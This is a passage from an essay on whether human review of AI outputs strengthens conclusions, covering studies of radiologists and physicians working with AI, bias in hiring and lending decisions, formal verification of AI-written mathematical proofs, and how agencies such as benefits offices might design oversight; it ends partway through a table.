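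Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported the trial's main result, the rate of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening didn't detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). This showed that AI support was no more than 20% worse, which the trial was designed to test, but not that it reduced interval cancers. Screening detected 80.5% of the cancers with AI support and 73.8% without it, and correctly cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer in both groups. According to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an earlier analysis found that AI support cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

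The trial doesn't prove that human review of AI works, because no group had its mammograms read by AI alone. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether the radiologists improved on the system or how often they dismissed its false alarms. The trial tested adding AI to screening by radiologists, and if anything, it is evidence about removing a radiologist. Most women in the AI group had one radiologist fewer read their mammograms, and the screening was no worse. For low- and intermediate-risk mammograms, the system could apparently replace most of what the second radiologist contributed.

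*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was high enough, the case went to a joint discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. The three readings together did better than the usual two. Because the radiologists first read each mammogram without the AI's result, their initial agreement with the AI can't have come from following it.

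In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues ran an experiment that varied whether professional radiologists saw an AI system's predictions, and whether they saw patient information that the AI didn't have. The patient information improved the radiologists' performance, but on average the predictions didn't. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the radiologists giving the predictions too little weight and treating them as independent of their own readings.

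The second mistake is easy to make. Suppose a patient has a 20% chance of pneumonia, or odds of 1 to 4. The radiologist sees a shadow on the X-ray and multiplies those odds by four. The AI's alert, on its own, would also multiply them by four. If the radiologist treats the two as independent, she gets odds of 4 to 1, or 80%. But if the AI was reacting to the same shadow, its alert adds hardly any evidence. If the two together should multiply the odds by only five, the correct probability is about 56%.

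Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, hospitals should usually give a case to either a radiologist or the AI, and rarely to a radiologist with AI assistance. One of them, Pranav Rajpurkar, and the cardiologist Eric Topol later argued for separating the two roles. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* quotes Topol as saying it is still too early for a definitive assessment.

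Radiologists can also trust a machine too much. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 of them to rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of which were wrong. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience gave the right rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right only about 20% of the time, and even the most experienced were right only about 46% of the time.

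### Doctors and language models

Much of the research since 2024 has concerned doctors who use large language models. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. Some could use GPT-4 as well as the usual references. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports a median score of 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who worked without it. So having a doctor make the final diagnosis lost most of what the model could have contributed.

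GPT-4 is now an old model, and the trial provided little evidence about whether doctors can spot bad advice, because the advice was mostly good. In later trials, researchers deliberately added errors to the advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained errors that the researchers had inserted. All the physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically.

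Physicians given the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% in the other group. Their leading diagnosis was correct in 76.1% of cases, against 90.5%. Looking at the recommendations was optional, and about 70% of physicians in both groups did so, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the errors left physicians worse off than if they had worked alone. It also had no untrained group, so the course may have helped, though it clearly didn't protect them fully.

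These figures allow a rough estimate of when such a doctor would improve on the model. If the physicians in the flawed group did as well as the others on their three sound cases, they must have reached the correct diagnosis in about 62% of the flawed ones. Doctors with sound advice still got nearly 10% of their cases wrong. Adding such a doctor to a model that is right 80% of the time would therefore raise accuracy to about 85%, but if the model is right 95% of the time, accuracy would fall to about 89%. The doctor stops helping once the model is right about 87% of the time. This estimate is too weak a basis for hospital policy, because it rests on 44 doctors and six invented cases and assumes that each planted error made the model's leading diagnosis wrong. But it does show why the same doctors could be valuable reviewers of one model and harmful reviewers of its successor.

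A trial that included a comparison group with no advice would be more informative about harm. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes one simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice made them much less accurate than they were with no advice. Correct advice made a correct decision ten times as likely, which presumably refers to odds, since few professionals would be right less than 10% of the time on their own.

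Seeing a model's reasoning may not help reviewers tell when it is wrong. In a 2025 study of rare blood diseases, *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, doctors answered first alone, then after seeing a model's answer, and then after seeing its reasoning. When the model's answer was misleading, doctors' answers often stayed the same or got worse, and reading the reasoning didn't change this. The estimates are so imprecise that only their direction means much. An unchanged answer could also mean that the doctor sensibly ignored the model, and doctors tended to rate its misleading answers poorly.

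Warning reviewers about likely errors may work better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) repeated the design with 72 physicians and ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half the physicians also saw the model's benchmark score and a coloured light showing how accurate each recommendation was likely to be, as rated by three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, though the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points. Because the lights directed them to likely errors, the trial isn't evidence that they could have found the errors themselves.

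### When the error is discrimination

A reviewer can also fail to notice a bias across many outputs when no single output looks wrong. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct for such a bias when they knew about it. For the study, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each participant saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one applicant from each pair. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic or decided how much borrowed money to repay, and participants earned more if they chose applicants who had done well or repaid more.

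About a third of the participants had no AI. Another third saw grades from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw grades from a "generic" system that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate.

Participants relied equally on the fair and generic systems. Without AI, they had somewhat favoured women. The fair system removed that preference, while the generic one replaced it with a preference for men. Human oversight therefore didn't stop the generic system's bias from affecting their decisions, even though they knew about it.

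Participants also often went against the system. Even when it gave one applicant a clearly better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following it. A reviewer can reject many recommendations and still pass on the model's bias if her rejections are unrelated to that bias. In interviews afterwards, participants said they wanted guidance about when to override the system, and complained that they never found out whether their decisions had been right.

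### Why some reviewers do better

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to reduce performance when the AI was better. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so they mostly involved weaker systems than those now in use. As systems improve, adding a reviewer will probably reduce performance on more tasks, unless the reviewer has something the system lacks.

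Reviewers who can tell when the model is wrong often have information it lacks. Angelova's better judges seem to have had some, as did the radiologists who saw the patient's details and perhaps the planners who made large changes. But access to such information isn't enough, since the weaker judges saw the same defendants in the same courtrooms and still needed to know which facts to ignore.

Reviewers also need the time and skill to use the information they have. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that the screeners could inspect the underlying records and had learned to make decisions before the score was introduced. Without either, they might have shown more automation bias, which leads to errors of omission, such as a pilot missing a problem because no alarm sounded, and errors of commission, such as a doctor ordering a needless biopsy because the software recommended it. Earlier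 studies found that complex tasks and time pressure make people rely on machines too much. People also defer more when an output is harder to check, and those are often the outputs that most need checking.

The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, leads people to abandon a tool after seeing it make mistakes, even if it makes fewer than they do. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that research on automation bias has mostly concerned diagnosis, where there is an answer to find, while research on aversion has mostly concerned predictions of what people will do. Nobody can predict behaviour perfectly, so users of such a tool are bound to see it make mistakes. A benefits agency could easily have both problems. An officer might accept a mismatched wage record without checking it, then reject a sound prediction about future earnings because the last one was wrong.

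Incentives can make reviewers more or less likely to defer to a model. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier research finding that having to justify decisions to other people reduces automation bias. But a reviewer who has to explain herself only when she departs from a recommendation has a reason to follow it. Albright interprets the Kentucky bail judges' response to lenient recommendations partly in this way, since a recommendation made mistakes less damaging to the judges.

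Reviewers may also do worse when the model is better. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, an experiment with recruiters, Dell'Acqua found that those who worked with a lower-quality AI learned to use it better and improved their performance. The more experienced recruiters accounted for this effect. He suggests that people stop making an effort when the machine seems good enough. A reviewer's record with last year's model may therefore be a poor guide to how carefully she will check this year's, though this doesn't mean that an agency should buy bad software.

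Practice alone doesn't seem to teach people when to distrust a model. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine say that participants in their experiment didn't learn to disregard poor recommendations, even with an explanation of how the algorithm worked. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, found that people can misjudge whether a system is getting better or worse. Although neither system in their study changed, participants who checked one that located objects in pictures thought it became less accurate, while those who checked one that identified the topics of texts thought it became more accurate.

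Honeycutt and colleagues' participants gave feedback to a system, which is different from getting feedback on their own decisions. A planner gets this second kind every month, when the sales figures arrive, but a screener who decides against an investigation may never hear about the family again.

### Answers nobody sees

The missing outcomes affect researchers as well as reviewers. After a benefits officer stops someone's payments, the agency may hear nothing more because he has given up or moved away. The officer may take his silence as a sign that she was right, and her record would then look better the more people she wrongly discouraged from appealing.

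Researchers can sometimes find out whether a reviewer was right by waiting. Interval cancers are a good measure because a missed tumour that grows will usually become apparent within a few years, whatever the radiologist decided. Some tumours never cause symptoms, however, so this measure can't settle how many of the additional cancers needed treatment. When waiting won't help, researchers can use Angelova's method, but it requires roughly random assignment of cases and reviewers who differ enough that some released people whom others would have detained. It also requires a recorded outcome. In bail cases, the recorded outcomes include arrests, which depend partly on where the police were looking.

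Later events may never show whether a claimant *meant* to deceive an agency, even if every officer had cleared him. The agency could compare its officers' conclusions with those of a more thorough investigation, but that would only show whether the officers agree with better-informed people.

Researchers who plant errors avoid these problems because they know the right answer in advance, but their trials are less realistic. Doctors who receive bad advice in three cases out of six have many chances to become suspicious. An officer whose model is wrong once in 50 files might see only sound results for weeks, and these trials don't show whether she would still be paying attention when the bad one came. The trials also mostly used written cases. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) instead tested spoken advice during a simulated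 consultation, and it too reported a sign of overreliance.

None of these studies followed reviewers who had only ever done the job with a model. Allegheny County's screeners had learned to read the records without a score, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether staff hired after the score was introduced would do as well. Those newer staff may have had much less practice at working out when the score is wrong.

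## Must the reviewer be human, and must every case be reviewed?

Suppose an agency replaces its careful officer with a program that requests payroll records from employers and compares them with the flags. Like her, the program confirms 90% of correct flags and 20% of incorrect ones. A flag it confirms is then exactly as likely to be correct as one she confirms, so if her review helped justify the agency's findings, the program's check must too. This is the substitution problem for anyone who thinks that conclusions need *human* review. If review matters because it adds evidence, any equally informative check will do, whether or not a person carries it out.

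An agency that cares only about how well supported its findings are could accept this and use whichever reviewer is cheaper. A defender of human review who rejects it has to name something a person can add that a program can't. She might say that people can find facts outside the record or question what an output means, or that only a person can be responsible for a belief.

### What a person might add

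The appeal to facts outside the record is epistemic, because those facts are evidence. But it supports review by whoever or whatever can get them, which need not be a human. If emergency doctors learn something useful by asking patients about blood thinners, a questionnaire could include the same question. One claimant might tell an officer, but never a machine, that his brother controls his bank account, while another might find the machine less embarrassing. The agency would have to find out which is more common, and the answer could change.

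In *To Boldly Go Where AI Must Not Go Alone*, Lehle and Kaesmayr (2026) offer a version of the argument from meaning that doesn't depend on what machines can do. They call a step non-delegable if the criteria for doing it well express human authority. Their example is a research method in which people sort passages of text into categories. An AI agent may propose a category, but a person must accept, modify or reject it, because a category is adequate if someone can defend it in argument. The researchers must then test the finished categories in discussion with others, such as their peers or the people they are studying.

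Lehle and Kaesmayr haven't tested the idea that only people can supply adequate categories, and it is partly true by definition. If an adequate category must have a human author, no machine can supply one, but it doesn't follow that the human's categories describe the texts better. The idea is more persuasive for an agency that has to decide whether "fraud" includes submitting a form that one suspects is wrong. A model that made this decision would be changing the claim it was supposed to check. But the agency needs to decide only once, before anyone opens a file. In Lehle and Kaesmayr's own design, a second AI agent applies the finished categories to the texts without a person approving each result.

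Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, gives the seemingly moral appeal to responsibility an epistemic form. Scientists can't check everything their colleagues do, so many philosophers think that scientific knowledge depends on trust. This trust is more than the reliance we place on a thermometer, because a colleague can betray it by faking data. When scientists use an instrument they don't understand, they trust the people who designed it. Koskinen argues that AI breaks this chain of trust when it is so opaque that nobody, including its developers, can take full, informed responsibility for how it works. She considers treating a scientist and an AI system as a single extended agent, but doubts that others could trust such an agent as they trust a colleague.

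Putting an officer's name on each flag wouldn't repair the chain, since she can't vouch for a process she doesn't understand. She would be responsible mainly in the sense of taking the blame. Responsibility can also make a reviewer more careful, but then she improves by better separating correct flags from incorrect ones, and the substitution problem returns. Koskinen could fairly reply that scientists need trust precisely where nobody can measure how well a reviewer does this, but that reply is stronger for a new experiment than for an agency with thousands of similar files.

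Koskinen accepts that opacity does no harm if AI only suggests a hypothesis and scientists justify it separately. Human minds are partly opaque too, but scientists have to give a public justification that other people can examine, rather than appeal to what happened in someone's head. In mathematics, a computer can sometimes supply a public justification, and since the 1970s philosophers have argued about whether people can rely on it.

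### Proofs too long to read

In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. They reduced the problem to nearly 2,000 configurations and used over 1,000 hours of computer time to check them. Thomas Tymoczko, in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), pointed out that no mathematician had surveyed the whole proof. Belief in the theorem therefore rested partly on empirical evidence, much as in physics, because it depended on the computer having worked properly. He compared this to Martian mathematicians accepting results because a genius called Simon says so, though he thought there was better evidence for trusting computers. Tymoczko didn't reject the theorem, but he thought that accepting it meant changing the idea of a proof.

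Tyler Burge replied to this kind of argument in *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998). He held that a person is entitled to accept something intelligible that is presented to her as true, unless she has stronger reasons not to. Burge extended this principle from a teacher's words to a computer's output, because he took intelligible output to be a sign of a rational source. On his view, a mathematician can accept the output without first establishing that the computer is reliable. She has to see the printout to read it, but seeing it only gives her access to the result and isn't part of the result's justification.

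An agency that knew most of its flags were wrong would have a strong reason not to accept the next one, so Burge's entitlement wouldn't help it much. But the entitlement does suggest that no general rule requires a person to check a computer's result before anyone may believe it.

Both human referees and a computer program have reviewed the proof of the Kepler conjecture. Thomas Hales announced in 1998 that he had proved no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than a grocer's pyramid of oranges. His proof consisted of about 300 pages of text and several gigabytes of programs and data. The *Annals of Mathematics* appointed 12 referees, who reported after several years that they were 99% certain the proof was correct but had run out of energy and couldn't certify all the computer calculations. The journal published the proof in 2005. By then Hales had begun a project to rewrite the proof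 in a formal language, so that a small, well-tested program could check every step. The project finished in 2014, having found mistakes in the original text. The program was better than the human referees at checking the steps.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, most of them produced by an unreleased model, according to *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), an article from Australia's computing society, ACS. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step.

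The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says OpenAI credited an internal audit with finding the problems. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), citing *Scientific American*, says experts found the error in the withdrawn papers.

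Infobae also quotes the mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some of the proofs without Lean verification will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, out of the roughly 4,000 it attempted. If those failures included convincing arguments that turned out to be wrong, someone reading an unchecked proof could use them to estimate how often the model produces such arguments.

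Even specialists can find the proofs difficult to read. The ACS article describes a mathematician who tried to read the manuscript on one of his favourite problems and said that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Aaronson (2026) argues in *The Mathocalypse* that mathematicians who understood the new ideas could use them to do many other things, so human understanding should stay central unless people are happy to leave that to AI too. This is a good reason for people to study a proof that a computer has already checked, but someone can be justified in believing that a theorem is true without understanding why.

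On 26 October, OpenAI announced that its model had proved part of another famous problem, the existence of Yang–Mills theory in physics. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that the company withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. Everyone else had to take the claim on trust, roughly as the Martians trusted Simon.

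### What Lean doesn't check

Lean can establish that a formal statement has been proved, but somebody still has to check that the statement expresses what the mathematician meant. *Fyan* (2026) gives an example from an exercise about two ways of rearranging the same objects. The exercise assumes that no object is moved by both rearrangements, and that doing one after the other puts everything back where it started. The formal version replaced the first assumption with the requirement that every object be moved by exactly one of the rearrangements. But an object that only one rearrangement moves can't end up back where it started, so the assumptions contradict each other and any conclusion follows from them. A computer could therefore verify the proof without establishing anything about the original exercise.

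*Paper2Lean* (2026), which describes an AI system for translating mathematical papers, examined how often this kind of mismatch happens. Four experts compared 494 formal statements with the 20 papers they came from and judged 473 faithful. The other 21 had all passed Lean's checks.

The formal proof may also differ from the written one. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a true statement, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, along with a bad proof that factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². At *x* = 0 this equals −1, when it should be 1. They asked for a Lean version of the argument, and the chatbot returned a correct proof using the right factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). Anyone who took the Lean proof as confirmation of the written argument would have been wrong.

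Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in the proof OpenAI announced in September for the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. For example, one estimate in the paper needs control of four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean version needs five. The researchers don't claim the written proof is wrong. Hindustan Times reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the code can support the theorem, but anyone using an estimate from the paper has to check that estimate separately.

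Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. This is a claim about all possible texts, so it doesn't show that a computer will mistranslate any particular one, or that a person would do better.

### When one model checks another

AI can already do some of the checking that formal proof leaves to people. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), researchers translated 50 theorems into Lean by hand and reviewed the translations. They then asked two AI models from different companies to look for mistakes. The models found mistakes in 11 translations and missing assumptions in seven of the original papers. The researchers checked these findings themselves, but the models had caught errors that human reviewers had missed.

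In *CausalSmith* (2026), an automated research system, two models recheck every formal statement without seeing the earlier review. This stops them from copying its verdict, but they could still misread a definition in the same way. The audit doesn't show how many mistakes both models missed.

Different models often make the same mistakes. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared over 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. With four options, random guesses among the wrong answers would match a third of the time. More accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. The study predates the models used in the *Annals* audit, so the exact figures may have changed.

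Suppose two models each answer 900 of 1,000 questions correctly. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong on about ten questions and give the same wrong answer on three or four. If they were instead both wrong on 50 and gave the same wrong answer on 60% of those, they would share 30 wrong answers. The answers they agree on would then be wrong 3.4% of the time, compared with 0.4% if their errors were independent.

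Defenders of human review have an epistemic argument that doesn't require people to be more accurate than machines, because people may make different mistakes. Koskinen describes a small printed pattern that made several kinds of image classifier report a toaster, whatever else was in the picture. A second classifier might well have repeated the first one's mistake, while almost any person would have noticed it. But the four examiners in the Mayfield case all made the same mistake, and an officer who reads the model's explanation before opening the file may come to repeat the model's mistake. The argument supports human review only while the reviewers' errors differ from the model's and from each other's, which an agency has to measure.

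AI reviewers can also be too strict. In *Beyond Compilation* (2026), human reviewers examined 74 formal statements that had passed Lean's checks but failed an automated test of faithfulness, and judged 16 of them faithful. A false alarm like this takes someone's time, whereas a missed mismatch can pass into every later proof that uses the statement. *Fyan* found that even the answer key for testing such reviewers could be unreliable. When its researchers rechecked 300 statements, they found 56 that the key wrongly called faithful and none that it wrongly called unfaithful. An AI reviewer that correctly objected to one of the 56 would have lost marks.

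### Every output, a sample or the system

Even if people make the best reviewers, there may not be enough of them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had set a goal of doubling productivity with AI. Proposed code changes grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The share of changes that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that received an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

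The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise. Under the removal test, this is only weak evidence that the missing human reviews had added little, because automated review expanded at the same time and may have made up for them, and because a count of reversals misses many security flaws and much code that is merely hard to maintain. He and colleagues conclude only that they found no evidence of a sudden drop in quality.

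Reviewers can also use their limited time differently. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed developers at a large software company. Of the respondents, 71% said they had concentrated more on concerns such as design and intent since AI began helping to write code, and 14% disagreed. More than half said they put more effort into checking that a change addressed the right problem, which is similar to checking that a formal statement matches what the mathematician meant. However, using AI for review wasn't associated with less difficulty keeping up.

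Reviewing a sample shows an institution how often its outputs are right, but not which of the unreviewed outputs are wrong. The sample also has to match the claim people want to make. In the *Paper2Lean* study, nearly 96% of the statements were faithful, which might be good enough for someone using a single statement. But only 13 of the 20 papers were free of mismatches, so 65% is the better figure for someone relying on a whole paper. That person could not calculate the 65% from the 96% alone, because if mismatches occurred at random, only about a third of papers with 25 statements each would be free of them.

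Green thinks governments should move most of the scrutiny to the system and the decision to adopt it. He examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of individual algorithmic decisions and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies ask, and that the policies make bad systems look acceptable. In Detroit, police wrongly arrested a Black man after a mistaken face match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigation, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks the more important mistake was choosing to use the system.

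Under his alternative, an agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all. Some uses would be unacceptable however accurate the system was. For the rest, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If it wanted people to oversee the algorithm, it would have to test experimentally whether they could, first with laypeople and then with the professionals who would do the job. The public or an elected body would then review the agency's report, and could refuse permission. The agency would also have to keep monitoring the system after adopting it.

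The tests are epistemic because they show how far anyone should rely on the system and its reviewers together. They go further than the certification Schmidt and Blatt propose, which doesn't require testing how well users perform. The public vote, by contrast, can make the agency's use of the system more legitimate, but a city council's approval of the model can't make a fraud flag more likely to be correct.

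Approving a system also gives less support to an individual conclusion than checking a proof does. A faithful formal proof supports its theorem even if the model that wrote it is usually wrong. Approval of a fraud model supports each flag only to the extent that the model is right in similar cases, so a person or a system would still have to read any evidence specific to the case, such as a letter from the claimant.

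## Designing review so that it supports the conclusion

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that a person overseeing a computer system must meet four conditions to be effective. The first is causal power, the ability to change what the system does or what follows from it. The second is epistemic access, which means knowing enough about the situation to see what is going wrong and what would help. The third is self-control, the ability to decide what to do and carry it out, which she may lack if she is exhausted or so bored that her mind wanders. The fourth is fitting intentions, which means wanting to do the job properly. They argue that the first three make her morally responsible for the result, and that effectiveness is this responsibility plus fitting intentions.

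Only epistemic access bears directly on whether a flag is correct. The other conditions determine whether what the officer knows affects the agency's finding. Suppose she discovers that the wages belong to another man. Her discovery won't change the finding if the software only lets her click "confirm", if she is too tired to follow it up, or if she dislikes the claimant and confirms the flag anyway. In the last case she is fully responsible, but her confirmation is no evidence that the flag is correct. Good intentions therefore help make the finding accurate, even though she can be responsible without them.

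Sterz and colleagues define effectiveness in terms of reducing risk, which isn't quite the same as reaching correct conclusions. An officer who cleared every flag would prevent all wrongful accusations but provide no evidence about who had committed fraud. If review is to support the agency's conclusions, the officer must also intend to find out which flags are correct.

Causal power can also take different forms. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes people who can only halt a process, people who make one choice at the end, and people whom the system consults repeatedly. An officer who can only stop a letter can't enter a new payslip and have the overpayment recalculated. Chiodo and colleagues argue that repeated exchanges make it easier to see how a result was reached but harder to say who is responsible for it. An agency may therefore have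 to accept less clarity about responsibility to get a better-supported finding.

### Inspection before the score

To inspect a flag, the officer needs evidence that the model didn't have, such as dated payslips, letters from the claimant and his answers to her questions.

The reviewer's judgment can also depend on when she sees the model's output. Sterz and colleagues warn that a score can act as an anchor, so that someone who sees a high one notices mainly the facts that fit it. Making people think about a case for a while before deciding seems to help, but it makes them like the system less. Another remedy is to withhold the output until they have made up their minds. The EDPS says that some AI-assisted radiology already works this way, and recommends the approach for tasks that aren't urgent.

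*AI Knows Best?* (2025), which tested people on decisions about tutoring, gives some support for hiding the AI's output. On questions where the AI was wrong, participants who saw only its label were wrong 66% of the time in one group and about 76% in another. Participants who saw no suggestion did significantly better on these questions. But they also didn't see the AI's correct suggestions, so hiding the output permanently could reduce accuracy overall.

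Asking for a first judgement before showing the output might preserve the benefits of both. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analysed 206 cases in which 27 people had first given a different answer from the AI's. People who were more confident in their first answer were less likely to switch (odds ratio 0.58, 95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.75). That ratio would lower a 50% chance of switching to about 37%. The analysis allowed for whether each answer was correct, so the result isn't just due to confident people being right more often. A confident first judgement might therefore help an officer reject a wrong flag but also lead her to reject a correct one. The analysis was exploratory, and it didn't compare these people with others who gave no first answer.

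Hiding the score isn't enough if the officer knows that the algorithm flagged every file she receives. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) seems to have dealt with this. Foxglove's *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm*, a campaign group's account of what it learned over three years, reports that caseworkers don't see the risk score and receive a randomised mix of high- and low-risk cases. If so, they can't tell whether the algorithm rated a case high-risk just because it was sent to them.

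Someone has to combine the score with the officer's judgement, and it is easy to do this badly, as the radiologists did when they treated an AI's alert as independent of their own reading. The agency could instead combine the two with a formula, using weights based on past cases it had investigated thoroughly.

A second officer should also judge each case without knowing what the first decided. The EDPS describes two versions of the "four-eyes principle": a sequential one, in which the second person reviews the first person's decision, and a parallel one, in which both judge the case independently. The parallel version reduces the first decision's influence. The EDPS gives no figures comparing the two, but a calculation illustrates how much they could differ. If two careful officers make independent mistakes, 88% of the flags they both confirm are correct. If the second officer copies the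 first in half of the files, the figure falls to about 72%, although every confirmed flag still has two signatures. The Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study showed that separate readings can work in practice, but it didn't compare them with readings in which the readers knew each other's conclusions.

### Explanations the officer can check

Explaining an output can make people more likely to accept it when it is wrong. In *AI Knows Best?*, adding written reasoning significantly increased over-reliance, while highlighting relevant parts of the text had no significant effect. In an experiment described by the EDPS, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants less accurately when they saw incorrect recommendations with limited but easily understood explanations. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), people received analysis written by a language model, either all at once or one piece at a time. Neither approach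 significantly changed their accuracy or how well they distinguished good recommendations from bad ones.

Explanations may work better when they make people think for themselves. *First Impressions* (2026) cites a study in which explanations with guided reflection reduced over-reliance and made diabetes predictions more accurate. But participants in *Engaging with AI* (2025) still tended to follow the AI when it was wrong, even though reflective questions prompted them to examine its reasoning.

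The most useful explanation for a fraud officer is probably one she can check against other evidence. For example, if she is told that the tax office recorded £640 from a bakery in May, she can look at the May payslips. Telling her that the pattern is consistent with hidden earnings only restates the flag in more persuasive language.

### Time, workload and training

The EDPS recommends giving reviewers enough time for the particular judgement they have to make. Someone can quickly confirm that a photograph shows a person driving, but deciding whether the driver is breaking the law takes longer. An agency can estimate the time it needs before it sets a target. If checking a flag properly takes 40 minutes, 670 flags will take about 447 hours, or 12 weeks of one officer's time. If the agency can spare only four weeks, it needs more officers or fewer flags.

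The EDPS also recommends fair working conditions, manageable workloads and managers who don't punish overrides. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment service let advisers override an algorithm that sorted jobseekers into categories. But many advisers had too much work and too little training, there were no clear guidelines on when to override it, and some managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. In Australia, the EDPS says, performance targets rewarded Robodebt staff for the number of debt notices rather than their accuracy.

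Training should cover how the system works, where it fails, what reviewers can do when it fails, and which mistakes are most harmful. It should also include real failures, since the EDPS cites evidence that encountering them in training can reduce automation bias. A benefits agency could use old cases in which the system flagged a claimant over wages that turned out to belong to someone else.

Like De-Arteaga and colleagues, Sterz and colleagues worry about reviewers who have to explain only their overrides. The agency could ask reviewers to explain their confirmations in the same detail.

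Another problem arises if the same officer has to both recover debts and prevent mistaken ones. When an institution can't separate these roles, Baum and Laux suggest that someone independent review patterns across many cases, and that the system show the officer where her judgements differ from independent benchmarks.

### Correction and the Validity Case

When an officer rejects a flag, the agency needs to know why, and a ticked box marked "override" doesn't record the reason. The wages might belong to someone else, the amount might be incorrect, or the amount might be correct but not be evidence of intent.

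Mukundan and colleagues propose a "Validity Case" for each claim that an institution relies on. This document would state the claim and explain why the data can be interpreted that way, what could undermine the inference, and why the evidence applies to the people concerned. It would also say what reliance is justified, who must answer a challenge, and when reliance must change. A software company could provide general evidence about its model, but an agency using the model would have to show that it worked for the agency's own claimants and staff.

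An assessor would then decide how far the agency could rely on the claim. Mukundan and colleagues set out four possible findings, which the table applies to a benefits agency.

| Finding | Response | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The claim has no defensible meaning | Reformulate or withdraw it | A high score shows a "dishonest character" |
| The claim is meaningful, but the evidence is insufficient | Get better evidence, narrow the use or withhold reliance | A wage discrepancy shows that a claimant meant to deceive |
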